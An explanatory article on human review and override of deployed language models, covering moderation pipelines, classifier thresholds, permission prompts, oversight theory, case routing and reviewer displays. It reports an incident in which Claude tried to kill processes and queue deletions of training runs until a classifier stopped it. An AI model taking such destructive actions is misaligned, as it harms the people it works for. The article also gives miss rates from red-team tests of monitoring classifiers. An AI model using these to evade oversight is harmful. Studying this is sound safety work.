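# Human review and override of deployed language models

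## What reviewers of a deployed language model do

Human review of a language model lets a person check what the model writes or does, and block, change or reverse it. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Once deployed, it may answer the public through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, work inside another company's product, or act as an agent, running commands and editing files to complete a task. The reviewer can be the person using the model, an employee of the company that built it, or a moderator of an online community. An override is a reviewer's decision that replaces, blocks or reverses what the system produced.

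Researchers and lawmakers mostly call this work human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence how the system runs or its effects. The definition excludes tracking performance statistics and making engineering decisions, even if the same person does them.

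### Two requests and the layers they meet

A reviewer is one part of an alignment system, which combines the model's trained behaviour with the written rules, classifiers, filters and human procedures that keep its outputs within what a company or community wants. These classifiers are smaller programs that sort text into categories such as "planning violence" or "harmless".

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what should happen when a user asks ChatGPT for help with violence, such as planning an attack on a public official. OpenAI trains the model to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning help that could enable violence, while leaving it free to discuss violence as history or news. This training is based on the Model Spec, which covers how the model should behave, and the Usage Policies, which cover what users may do. Automated systems also analyse what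 users write and how they behave over time. When one of these systems flags material for attention, a trained employee reads it along with the surrounding conversation.

That employee can dismiss the case, conclude that the user broke the rules, or escalate it to someone with more expertise or authority. For a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account and tries to stop the user from opening another. If the conversation points to an imminent and credible danger to other people, the company notifies the police. A banned user can appeal. This is OpenAI's own account, which includes no figures for how many flags people read or how often they misjudge them.

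A classifier can reroute even a harmless request. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the company's tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Suppose that, soon after the launch, a patient pasted in some blood test results and asked what they meant. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a classifier would catch the question and send it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The patient would still get an answer, with a notice that the model had switched.

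Nobody at Anthropic would have looked at that question, so only the patient was in a position to notice the mistake. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the options a user has, which are to switch back, reword the message, or send feedback. Switching back may not be enough, since the original question stays in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so something the user never typed can cause a block.

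In this second example, people set the general rule but did not judge the individual case. Anthropic's staff drew the original boundary, and in August 2026 they revised it by rewriting the document that defines what the classifier should block, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions then triggered the switch about 85% less often. The change helps the next patient with a blood test, but not the earlier one. A user whom OpenAI bans, by contrast, gets a human judgement on the individual case and a chance to contest it.

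### Three kinds of reviewer

The user is the reviewer closest to an agent's actions. Many agents show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve one action, such as deleting a folder, before it runs. The user can refuse, and usually knows better than anyone what the task was meant to achieve. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user has to get the work done while also looking for reasons to stop it.

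The figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that the first job often takes priority. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% is weak evidence by itself, since most commands are routine and deserve approval. Anthropic still concluded that many people approve prompts by reflex, and in August 2026 it began having a classifier make these decisions by default on most of its subscription plans. The prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

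Safety staff at the company that runs the model see only a small part of its traffic, mostly what an automated system has flagged. They can take a wide range of actions against accounts, from warnings to bans, but they cannot recall an answer that the user has already read. Their access also raises a privacy problem. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps 30 days of prompts and outputs from its most capable models, even for many business customers that had opted out of storage. By default no employee can read them, but a small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation that has been flagged, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

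Some of those customers objected, which led to a wider role for the third kind of reviewer, who works for the deployer, an organisation that offers or uses a model built by someone else. Anthropic developed an arrangement under which the monitored data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes the company as explaining that many customers had said the reviewer "needs to be one of their own". Flags now go to the customer, and a regulated firm must staff the alert queue itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

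An online forum moderator is in much the same position as the deployer's employee, since both apply local rules that the model's maker did not write. The moderator can delete a post that a model wrote, or restore one that an automated filter removed, but cannot retrain the model.

### Before, during or after

People can review a language model's work at three points. They can approve each output before it takes effect, which specialists call a "human in the loop". They can supervise the running system and step in when something looks wrong (a "human on the loop"). Or they can examine the work later by auditing it, hearing appeals or reading flagged conversations. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, adds that the first two kinds of review each need an escalation path with named people and response times, and a formal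 right to refuse or replace an output.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) treats oversight during operation as the most consequential, because a person can still prevent the harm. Some actions can only be stopped at that stage. During one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. A classifier stopped the commands, and an audit the next morning would have been too late to prevent the losses.

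Later review has advantages when the damage is reversible. The reviewer can take time, compare cases and notice a pattern that no single message reveals. Some work also reaches a person after the agent has finished but before anything depends on it. Engineers at Nuro, for example, use Claude Code for overnight research and receive the finished code changes for review in the morning. Review is therefore timely if the reviewer acts before the output has consequences, even if the agent stopped working hours earlier.

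### Misses and false alarms

Any check, human or automated, can make two kinds of error. It can miss a wrong or harmful output, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging or blocking an acceptable one. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the check detects, so a check with a catch rate of 90% misses one in ten.

Many automated checks produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example from medicine in which a model's answer makes four claims and clinical guidelines support three of them, so the answer scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.85 would send the answer to a reviewer, while a threshold of 0.70 would release it without review. If the unsupported claim is a wrong dose, the lower threshold misses an error, but if the claim is correct and the guidelines don't mention it, the higher threshold raises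 a false alarm. The score is the same in both cases, so the choice of threshold depends on which mistake is worse.

Anthropic made that choice openly in biology, accepting many false alarms as a "safety margin" because a single miss might help someone build a weapon. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other, and Anthropic presents the August update as that kind of improvement. The 85% figure is not enough to confirm this, because it counts only how often the classifier fired. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches harmful requests but doesn't give a catch rate.

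Published miss rates also need careful interpretation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted artificial attacks in records of coding sessions to test the classifier that replaces permission prompts. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but part of that test used attacks Anthropic had already studied. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

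A person who reviews the classifier's outputs provides a second check but also makes errors. Reviewers may accept a bad output because a machine suggested it, which is called automation bias. They may also trust themselves too much and replace a correct output with a worse one, which is called a wrong override.

### What the review is for

People ask for a "human in the loop" for several reasons, and Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to three traditions. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm. In debates over autonomous weapons, the human authorised a grave action. In machine learning, the human supplied examples and corrections for the system to learn from. A user who clicks "approve" in a coding agent may be doing all three at once without knowing it.

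The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors, and Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as its main purpose. Companies also use reviewers to judge context, since the same sentence can belong to a novel or to a real threat. OpenAI gives this as its reason for human review, saying that automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent. Handling complaints is different because the reviewer starts from the user's objection and has to reconsider a decision the company has already made. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to an appeal form, and the company's safety team can then investigate why the account was disabled.

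Corrections can also change the model. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when testing or monitoring turns up harmful outputs, the safety team can work with the training staff to adjust the reward models, which score answers during training, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. But a tired user may approve a command just to get on with the job, and if the company counts that approval as evidence of a good action, training may favour actions that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a danger but have not measured it.

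The remaining purpose of review is to make someone responsible for the outcome. This is the easiest purpose to satisfy on paper, because a name and a signature are enough, so an organisation can keep meeting it even after its reviewers have stopped catching anything.

### When review can work

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, tried to state what a reviewer needs in order to be effective. They propose four conditions and hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if all four are met:

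- **Causal power:** the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the reviewer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the reviewer can decide on any available course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a hopelessly dull task may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

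On this view, the first three together define moral responsibility, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions.

Suppose a clinician reads a model's summary of a patient's history and can press "accept" or "reject", but cannot open the medical record. The clinician has causal power, because the button works, and is rested and wants the patient to be safe. But the clinician lacks epistemic access, because there is no way to check the summary against the record. Suppose also that five in every hundred summaries contain a serious error that cannot be detected from the text, and that the clinician rejects ten in every hundred. Because the clinician cannot tell which summaries are faulty, those ten will include, on average, 0.5 faulty summaries and 9.5 sound ones. The clinician therefore rejects 10% of the faulty summaries and 10% of the sound ones, and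 rejecting more often raises both percentages equally.

By the definition above, this clinician is not morally responsible for the errors that get through. A hospital that pointed to the clinician's approval would be pointing at someone who could not have known. (Sterz and colleagues caution that their definition is no blueprint for legal responsibility, which varies between areas of law.)

In the opposite case, a reviewer can see the evidence but has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does not work. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment which suggests that people's sense of what they know is linked to whether they have a real choice. Participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less connected to the crash, and less knowledgeable, than those who had one. These results describe how overseers perceive their position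 and do not show how many errors they would catch.

These conditions help to separate formal sign-off from substantive review. In formal sign-off, which Chaturvedi and colleagues call ceremonial, someone approves the output and the procedure is complete. In substantive review, the person questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. Two older systems that were not language models show how an organisation can end up with ceremonial sign-off. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but the European Union's supervisor describes heavy workloads, poor training and local managers who sometimes prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated welfare debt notices. They had the power and, in theory, the understanding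 to stop a wrong notice, but management set targets for the number issued, and many went out without proper review.

The problem in Robodebt was what the organisation rewarded, so showing more evidence on the screen would not have fixed it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accordingly applies the four conditions to the reviewer's whole job, including autonomy, stimulating tasks and a sense that the work matters, but acknowledges that good design cannot rule out bad intentions.

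The conditions rely heavily on vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings need different powers. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard a faulty ranking and report it. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but do not say how much of it a given use requires.

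## How cases are selected for human review

People can read only a tiny share of what passes through a popular service, so a person or a program has to choose which cases they review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2023, when the site carried 60 billion posts a month and had about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

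A conversation with a language model can reach a reviewer because a classifier gave it a high score, it met a fixed rule, it was in a random sample, a user reported it, or the model itself escalated it. Each of these routes can miss harmful conversations, for different reasons.

### Scores, thresholds and the size of the queue

Classifiers do most of the sorting. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research and industry practice, describes the usual arrangement, in which small, fast models check everything and larger language models handle grey areas such as sarcasm, because running a large model on every post would be too slow and expensive. A conversation that the small model scores as plainly harmless never reaches the large model or a human reviewer, so neither can catch harmful conversations that the small model wrongly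 clears.

When harm is rare, even an accurate classifier produces a review queue made up mostly of false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful (the base rate), for a total of 100 harmful conversations. A classifier with a catch rate of 95% flags 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, it adds 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.9% of the 10,094 flagged conversations are harmful.

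At three minutes per flag, a reviewer who reads for six hours a day gets through 120, so this queue needs about 84 reviewers. Raising the threshold shrinks it dramatically:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 95% | 80% |
| False alarms among harmless conversations | 1% | 0.1% |
| Flags per day | 10,094 | 1,080 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 95 (0.9% of flags) | 80 (7.4% of flags) |
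| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 20 |
| Reviewers needed | about 84 | 9 |

The stricter threshold needs 75 fewer reviewers but misses 15 more harmful conversations a day. Those 15 are scattered among 9,014 extra flags, so finding each one takes about 30 hours of reading. The average across all 95 harmful conversations in the queue is about five hours, which obscures how few the last 75 reviewers find. Thirty hours of reading is justified to find a conversation about a planned shooting, but not one containing a mild insult. The calculation assumes that reviewers stay alert when 99 of every 100 flags are harmless.

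Some real base rates are higher than one in 10,000. The Decoder reports OpenAI's estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and that 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million users, the first figure comes to 1.2 million people a week. Reading one three-minute conversation from each would occupy 2,000 reviewers, even if the classifier raised no false alarms. These estimates are not rates of harmful output, because they count users who may be in distress, and the model may have answered many of them well.

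Classifiers are also weaker on ordinary human writing than some tests suggest. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) used macro F1 to score moderation tools on ten combined collections of hand-labelled posts. Macro F1 has a maximum of 1, reflects both misses and false alarms, and weights safe and unsafe text equally. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.77 and Llama Guard, an open moderation model, scored 0.74, whereas such tools averaged 0.92 on machine-written test sentences. Both OpenAI's tool and Llama Guard let through a tweet that expressed distrust of female football commentators but contained no slur for a classifier to recognise.

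Some of these apparent misses may be labeling errors, since one post marked as offensive is about eating yellow snow as a child. Because almost half of the collected posts are unsafe, the scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms the tools would raise when harm is rare.

### Rules, reports and random samples

A fixed rule sends every case that meets a written condition to a person, whatever its score. For example, Claude Code brings back permission prompts after three blocked actions in a row. Rules are predictable, and an organisation can use them to guarantee that someone looks at rare but serious cases. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. As Kath and colleagues recount, moderation once consisted largely of searching for particular slurs, and abusers can avoid a word list by switching to coded phrases that only insiders recognise.

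User reports can bring in cases that no rule or classifier was designed to catch, because users often have information that the software lacks. Thousands of readers may see a harmful post on a public forum, and any of them can report it, but usually only one person sees a private conversation with a chatbot. That person has no reason to report the conversation if they asked for help with an attack and received it, and they won't know to report an answer that was false but convincing.

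Random sampling has neither weakness, since every conversation has the same chance of selection, but it finds almost no harmful conversations. In the example above, eight or nine reviewers reading 1,000 random conversations a day would find one harmful conversation every ten days, while the same staff reviewing the stricter classifier's flags would find 80 a day. The looser threshold misses five harmful conversations among about 990,000 unflagged ones, so auditors who read 1,000 random unflagged conversations a day would find one roughly every 200 days.

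A clean sample is also weak reassurance. If auditors read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and find no harm, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged conversations is harmful, which would still allow nearly 1,000 harmful conversations a day. Auditors can improve their odds of finding harm by sampling more heavily just below the classifier's threshold, but they will then see fewer of the harmful conversations that it scored far below the threshold.

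Random samples are still worth reviewing because they show where the other routes fail. Reviewers normally label only the cases that the software sends them, which Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling, and those labels then train the next version of the software. If a classifier never sends a certain kind of post for review, it never receives a correction about it, so the error can persist indefinitely. Their proposed algorithm reserves a place in the queue for one post at a time whose label would improve future decisions, even if that post is not the most urgent.

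### When a review is worth its cost

The basic rule is to send a case to a person when the expected loss that the review avoids is greater than the cost of the review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out a simple version. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *E* the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a review. Acting on the answer costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, and escalating costs *R*. Escalation is therefore cheaper whenever

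*p* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should escalate a case whenever its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. If the model's confidence is ten percentage points too high, it will escalate only when that likelihood is below 65%, and will act on some answers that a person should have reviewed.

This version assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers correct only half of the errors they see, a review avoids half as much loss, and the threshold in the same example drops from 75% to 50%. Less accurate reviewers should therefore receive fewer cases, and a company that assumes they are perfect will send them too many.

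Under this rule, the most uncertain cases are not always the ones most worth reviewing. Lykouris and Weng describe a common practice in which software removes posts that score above an upper threshold, keeps those below a lower one and sends the rest to human reviewers. Suppose a post has an even chance of being an insult, and a wrong decision either way does one unit of harm. Review prevents half a unit of harm on average. Now suppose a message is 98% likely to be a joke and 2% likely to be a real threat, and that ignoring a threat does 40 units of harm while deleting a joke does one. The expected harm is 0.8 units if the message stays up and 0.98 if it is deleted, so review prevents 0.8. The message is therefore more worth reviewing than the possible insult, even though it is almost certainly harmless.

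The value of reviewers' time also changes from hour to hour, and fixed thresholds don't adjust for this. The 84 reviewers in the earlier example can read 10,080 flags a day. If a news event raises the number of flags by 20% for five days, they finish the week about 10,000 flags behind, which is a full day's work for all of them, and every urgent case waits behind the backlog.

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends a post to the review queue only if the expected loss from leaving it unreviewed outweighs the delay it would impose on the posts behind it. The algorithm estimates that delay from the number of posts already waiting. In their mathematical model, excess loss grows in proportion to how long posts stay visible when a platform relies on software alone or people alone, but only with the square root of that time under the algorithm. They prove this result and support it with simulations,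 assuming that reviewers always recognise harm.

### Asking the model, or training it to defer

A model could apply the cost rule itself and ask for help when it is likely to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models do this by giving eight of them decisions that people had already made, such as whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic or whether a lender approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most trials, the prompt also included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases, so the researchers could see the accuracy at which each model stopped escalating.

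The accuracy above which a model acted more often than it escalated varied widely. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, while Llama 3.3 70B escalated more than half the time at every level of accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its behaviour. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. A company that swaps one model for another could therefore unintentionally change how many cases reach its staff.

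Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as a review, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. The small model Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62% to 79%, but only with both changes. Further training on worked examples of the cost calculation brought that model to almost 100%, including on a type of decision that was not in its training.

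That last result is less impressive than it looks because the prompt still supplied the accuracy figure, so the model only had to read it and do the arithmetic. Without the figure, the trained model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. In real use, nobody can tell the model how likely it is to be right about a particular case.

Learning to defer, a line of research that Lykouris and Weng's work extends, trains a system on past cases to predict when handing a case to a person is worthwhile. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to assess a language model's moderation decisions. For each post, the language model answers that it breaks the rule, that it does not, that the evidence is insufficient, or that the rule is unclear. The selector uses that answer, the model's stated confidence and the probabilities the model assigned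 to the possible answers to estimate the chance that the model is correct. It is trained on cases where the right answer is known, and it sends the post to a person if the estimated chance is too low. The last two answers also help with routing, since a post with insufficient evidence should go to a senior reviewer, while an unclear rule should be improved.

The usual alternative is to escalate whenever the model's probabilities are spread across several answers. This fails when the model is confidently wrong. A model that doesn't recognise a coded insult will give "harmless" a very high probability, so the post won't be escalated. Its probabilities may also be spread out for many posts that it judges correctly, which fills the queue with cases where reviewers only confirm the model's decision.

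Bachar and colleagues tested the selector on about 900 moderation decisions by GPT-4o-mini. They estimated that accepting every decision without review cost $127. Three rules based only on uncertainty sent over 330 cases to people and cost between $132 and $138, more than no review. The selector sent 148 cases and cost $38.

The $38 overstates the gain because the paper's formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds a cost for each missed error, but also subtracts the loss avoided for each caught one. The published figures imply that missed errors and reviewers' time together cost around $125 with the selector, about the same as trusting the model every time, and more than $200 with the uncertainty rules. The selector is still far better at choosing cases. Whether review saves money depends on its price. The experiment set this at 64% of the cost of an error, so under the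 cost rule, review is worthwhile only for answers that are more than 64% likely to be wrong.

The selector's advantage was also smaller on videos in 12 languages, and for some models it disappeared. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering worsened the results, because it raised the model's confidence without making that confidence more accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a similar effect in Qwen3.5-9B, which escalated less often when it reasoned for longer without being told the costs.

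### Sending a person part of a case

Human review can cover just part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of a long document most need human judgement once an AI has assessed all of them. Their rule for assigning parts to people multiplies how strongly the human judgement of a part affects the final decision by how much that judgement varies in ways the AI's assessment cannot predict.

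How much a reviewer adds differs from how large the AI's error is. Suppose an AI rates the originality of every scientific paper two points too high. Subtracting two corrects every rating, so no reviewer is needed. A reviewer adds most when the AI gives every paper the same originality score, because that score may be close to the human average but can't be used to tell which papers are original.

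Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and whether the evidence supports the claims. Three inexpensive models scored each paper on every aspect. A language model extracted the human scores for these aspects from the reviews people had written at the time. The researchers then predicted each paper's average review score, on a scale of 1 to 10, from the AI scores and a few of the human ones.

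On its own, GPT-5-mini judged papers poorly. Its overall scores were off by 1.87 points on average, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A statistical model fitted to its aspect scores reduced the error to about 0.70. The error was 0.481 with human scores for all ten aspects, and 0.475 when GPT-5-mini's scores were combined with human scores for only three. For the other two language models, the error with three human scores was within 0.013 of the error with all ten.

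Simpler selection methods did much worse. When people judged two aspects, picking those where the AI and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree increased the error by 0.08 to 0.14 points. Picking by importance alone was often worse than picking at random.

The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list of those three would have done just as well, so the experiment supports setting good priorities in advance more than deciding afresh for each case. The researchers collected no new human reviews and extracted the human scores from the same reviews that determined the final score, so the match is probably too good. When they used one reviewer's aspect scores to predict the average of the others, three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between the AI alone and the AI combined with all ten human scores.

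The rule never selected ethics for human review. It selects topics on which human scores vary, and the ethics scores hardly varied because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned ethics. A company that chose cases this way could overlook a rare and serious danger for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations name such matters in advance and always have a person judge them. In their data, this added one question per paper and barely reduced accuracy. They also recommend a full human review of a random share of cases, since otherwise nobody checks the parts that the rule leaves to the AI.

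### A flag is not a review

Software may respond to a flag by blocking an answer, showing a hotline number or adding a line to a log, but a person reads the conversation only if someone has set up a procedure that sends it to them.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI alleges that the company's moderation software scored every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, a figure Fortune (2025) also reported. The software allegedly flagged 181 of these with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The complaint also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. It alleges that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and flag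 messages for human review, but chose not to do either in cases of suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company calls the death a tragedy and argues that the full chat history shows other causes. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

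OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day Raine's family first sued, describes human review only for users who are planning to harm others. The measures it lists for self-harm, such as supportive replies, blocked answers and referrals to crisis lines, are automatic. OpenAI also says there that it does not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If the system worked this way during Raine's conversations, a higher score would not have sent them to a human reviewer, because review depended on the type of harm.

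In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that some content got past its blocks because a classifier underestimated how serious it was, and says it is adjusting the thresholds. That would help with messages that score just below them, but it would not have helped with the last photograph Raine sent, which the complaint says scored 0% for self-harm. The warning signs were in the preceding months of messages, which a system that scores one item at a time cannot take into account. A rule that counted flags per user could have detected the alleged rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20.

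OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger and that ChatGPT can use when replying in later conversations. In OpenAI's tests on simulated high-risk conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. The post does not describe sending the summaries to a human reviewer.

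## What the reviewer sees before deciding

A reviewer decides from what is on the screen, which is usually a small part of what the system has stored. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes how people review medication instructions that a language model has rewritten in plain language, for example for a patient with a cognitive disability. If software detects that the new text contradicts the prescription or leaves out a safety warning, a reviewer must compare the text with its source before the patient receives it. The reviewer then approves the text, rejects it or asks for a revision, and records the reasons. The researchers have built this system but report no tests with users.

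Other screens add the system's own verdict, its confidence and an explanation. These save the reviewer work but also make it easier to agree without checking.

### The output, the conversation and the source

A reviewer who sees only the output can judge its tone and clarity and spot obvious rule-breaking, but can seldom tell whether a statement is true. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, though a model can produce both when it is wrong. Experienced programmers made a similar mistake when they treated an agent's written plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

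The surrounding conversation helps a reviewer tell fiction from a real threat. But a long conversation takes time to read, and a reviewer who sees only an excerpt or summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

Source material helps most when the reviewer can compare it directly with the output. If the prescription says 5 mg and the rewritten instructions say 50 mg, the reviewer can find the error in seconds. The comparison won't reveal a mistake in the prescription itself, because the two texts will agree.

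### The rule in question

A moderator may have to apply a rule book that runs to many pages. Kath and colleagues describe systems in which a language model highlights the relevant rules so the moderator doesn't have to search for them. But the moderator may then consider only whether a highlighted rule fits, and not look for a better one.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this risk with 450 people who reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Participants chose which German criminal law each post broke. One group worked without help, one had an AI assistant that showed a single law already highlighted with a short reason, and one had an assistant that showed arguments for and against several laws with none selected. Everyone with an assistant reported one post for which it favoured the right law and one for which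 it favoured a wrong law.

When the assistant was wrong, 46% of the people who saw a highlighted law chose the right one, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments for and against. Wrong suggestions misled people most when they were nearly right, such as when the assistant suggested the law on public incitement to crime instead of the law on hate speech.

When the assistant was right, reviewers were slightly more accurate with the highlighted law than with arguments for and against (87% against 82%), though that gap could be chance. They were also faster, with a median of 204 seconds against 236. Taken at face value, these figures mean that arguments for and against lead to better overall accuracy than the highlighted law only if the assistant is wrong more than about one time in seven. A company with a more accurate assistant might still prefer the arguments if the remaining mistakes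 are serious.

When a model quotes a rule word for word, the reviewer can confirm that the rule exists, but not that it applies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) first obtains a model's moderation decision, then prompts the model for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy. The model therefore writes its reasons after making the decision, and it is prompted to support that decision whether or not it is correct.

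### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separates the effects of evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. People recruited online judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

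Across 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. The researchers therefore tested ways of helping people with this difficult set. They divided raters from the same pool into ten groups. One group worked without help, and the other nine each saw a different version of the fact-checker's work.

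Individual raters with no help scored 69.3%. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations scored 73.3%, the only statistically clear improvement. This display helped raters when the fact-checker's verdict, which they did not see, was right. It did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong, as raters scored 64.0% on those sentences with the display and 61.5% without help.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% accuracy when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help, so the gain and loss roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the verdict and a confidence score also did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong, even though the confidence score for those sentences never exceeded 62%.

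The confidence scores were fairly accurate but of limited use to reviewers. About 40 in every 100 verdicts with a score of 60% are wrong, and the reviewer can't tell from the score which ones. Such a score can justify sending a sentence to a person, but that person still needs evidence to decide.

Jain and colleagues also tried a debate display, which showed the fact-checker's arguments both for and against the sentence being accurate. Raters showed no sign of misplaced trust, but the display produced no gain either. It had about twice as much text as the next longest display, and raters may have ignored it.

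Evidence can mislead too, since the fact-checker chooses which pages to quote. Raters read on the screen that the quotations were genuine but the sources might be untrustworthy or irrelevant. The fact-checker may also have sometimes drawn the wrong conclusion from sound evidence, which would explain why hiding the conclusion helped.

The researchers used the fact-checker's verdicts on sentences where its confidence was high and the majority vote of people on the rest. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when those people had evidence to help them and 89.3% when they were unaided. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the evidence-assisted round was open to people who had taken part before.

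With practice, unaided individuals improved, scoring 82.7% on the full set in a third round, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer gave them a significant advantage on the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than no help. Trained staff may resemble these practised raters more than the novices, so a company can't assume that the display it first chooses will keep working.

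### Why a good explanation can support a bad answer

An explanation helps a reviewer catch mistakes only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong. A language model can argue clearly and confidently for a right or a wrong answer, so reviewers may learn very little about whether the answer is correct from how well the explanation is written. An explanation that makes reviewers more willing to accept every answer can raise overall accuracy while letting more errors through.

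Suppose a system gives 100 verdicts, 90 right and ten wrong, and a reviewer accepts 80% of each kind. The reviewer accepts 72 right verdicts and rejects two wrong ones, making 74 good decisions. If fluent explanations raise acceptance to 90% for both kinds, the reviewer accepts 81 right verdicts and rejects one wrong one, making 82 good decisions. Accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, but the catch rate, the share of wrong verdicts rejected, falls from 20% to 10%. A company that measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had improved its review.

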